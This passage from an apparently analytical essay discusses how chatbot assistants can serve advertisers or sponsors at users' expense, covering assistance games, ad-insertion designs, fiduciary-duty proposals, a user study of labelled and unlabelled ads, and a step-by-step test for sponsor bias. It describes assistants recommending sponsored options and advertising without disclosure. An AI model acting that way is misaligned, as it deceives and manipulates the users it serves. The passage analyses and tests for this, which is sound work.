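Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues proposed in 2016 to build the common purpose into the machine's objective. In their framework, now often called an assistance game, a person and a machine receive the same reward, which depends on something that only the person knows. Write $\theta$ for the person's preferences. The machine starts with a probability for each possible $\theta$, revises these as it watches what the person says and does, and chooses its own action $a_M$ to maximise the reward it expects the person to get:

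$$a_M^* = \arg\max_{a_M}\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[R(s, a_H, a_M; \theta)\big]$$

Here $s$ is the situation and $a_H$ is the person's action. If a traveller turns down a fast but expensive flight, the assistant should raise its estimate of how much she cares about price. It also gains by asking her a question if the answer could change its choice. The reward doesn't include a commission, so the assistant has no incentive to favour a sponsor. CollabLLM applied a similar idea to dialogue by training an assistant with simulated users who each had a hidden goal.

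An assistance game gives the user and the assistant the shared purpose that Grice's principle requires, provided that its designers make the user the person whose reward counts, which they might not. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) proposes a system for placing ads in a chatbot's answers to maximise "social welfare", defined as the sum of the advertisers' and the platform's utilities. The design tries to keep ads coherent with the conversation, but that sum does not include the user's benefit, so an assistant could cooperate perfectly with the advertisers and the platform while acting against the user's interests.

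The machine also learns $\theta$ from people's behaviour, which reflects what they want at the time. Unless the designers model people's mistakes and changes of mind, the machine in an assistance game will favour the midnight letter over the job.

### Requiring loyalty

Another approach is to make serving the user a legal duty. A fiduciary, such as a doctor, lawyer or investment adviser, must act in the client's best interests and may not profit at the client's expense without consent. Erickson argues that when a chatbot presents itself as an adviser, the company should design it to meet the same standard. The law currently imposes no such general duty on these companies.

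The proposal suits cases where people hire experts whose advice they can't check, which is where cheap talk does the most damage. A duty backed by penalties discourages self-serving advice. It also lets an honest adviser commit to honesty, which the sender in Crawford and Sobel's model would like to do but can't.

Erickson answers three objections. The first is that a tool cannot owe anyone loyalty, and he replies that the duty can fall on the companies that design and deploy it. The second is that the duty is impractical, and he replies that medical offices and law firms could have said the same. The third is that a fiduciary would override the user's choices, and he replies that it can advise against something and still provide the information. His second reply is the weakest. A court can ask whether one doctor treated one patient properly, but a chatbot gives millions of answers on every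 subject, and few users could show that a sponsor changed the answers they received.

Wu and colleagues point out that US consumer law already prohibits deceptive advertising, and that the Federal Trade Commission has acted against a site whose apparently objective rankings depended on payment. *Monetizing Intelligence* reports that Senator Edward Markey has introduced a bill that would ban chatbot advertising to minors. The paper also models a cap on advertising and finds that it reduces the number of answers spoiled by ads, but also the revenue that pays for good answers.

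### Disclosing the conflict

Disclosure is the mildest remedy, because it leaves the conflict in place and relies on the user to allow for it. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested whether users make that allowance. They built a chatbot that worked personalised product recommendations into its answers, and had 179 people use a version with no ads, unlabelled ads or labelled ads.

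Even when the ads were labelled, 49% of participants didn't notice them. Very few clicked on the label, and several asked the chatbot about its advertising instead. Participants rated answers with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than answers without ads. When the ads were labelled, they found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive. Once they knew about the ads, participants described the practice as manipulative.

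A company that trained a model on ratings like these would teach it to advertise without saying so. The results also suggest that a small label protects only the people who see it, and that those people trust the whole answer less, much as the hearer in the cheap-talk model discounts everything a biased speaker says. A disclosure next to the recommendation would be harder to miss. Tang and colleagues suggest building advertising controls into the conversation, because people looked for them there.

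A developer can check whether disclosure is all that a sponsor changes.

1. Write questions for which the user's purpose settles the best answer, such as finding the cheapest flight that arrives before noon.
2. Run each question with no sponsor in the system prompt, and again with a sponsor drawn at random from the available options.
3. Compare how often the assistant recommends the same option when it is sponsored and when it is not. If the assistant serves the user's purpose, the two rates should match.
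4. Among the answers that recommend a sponsored option, count how many say so and how many give the price of the alternative.

With 100 runs of each kind, the difference in step 3 has a margin of error of up to about 14 percentage points, so detecting a small bias takes many more runs. Where possible, the developer should identify the recommended option by matching its flight number rather than by having a model judge the reply. When Maier and colleagues had three models judge the same 1,000 replies, the share classed as recommending the sponsored flight ranged from 47% to 71%.
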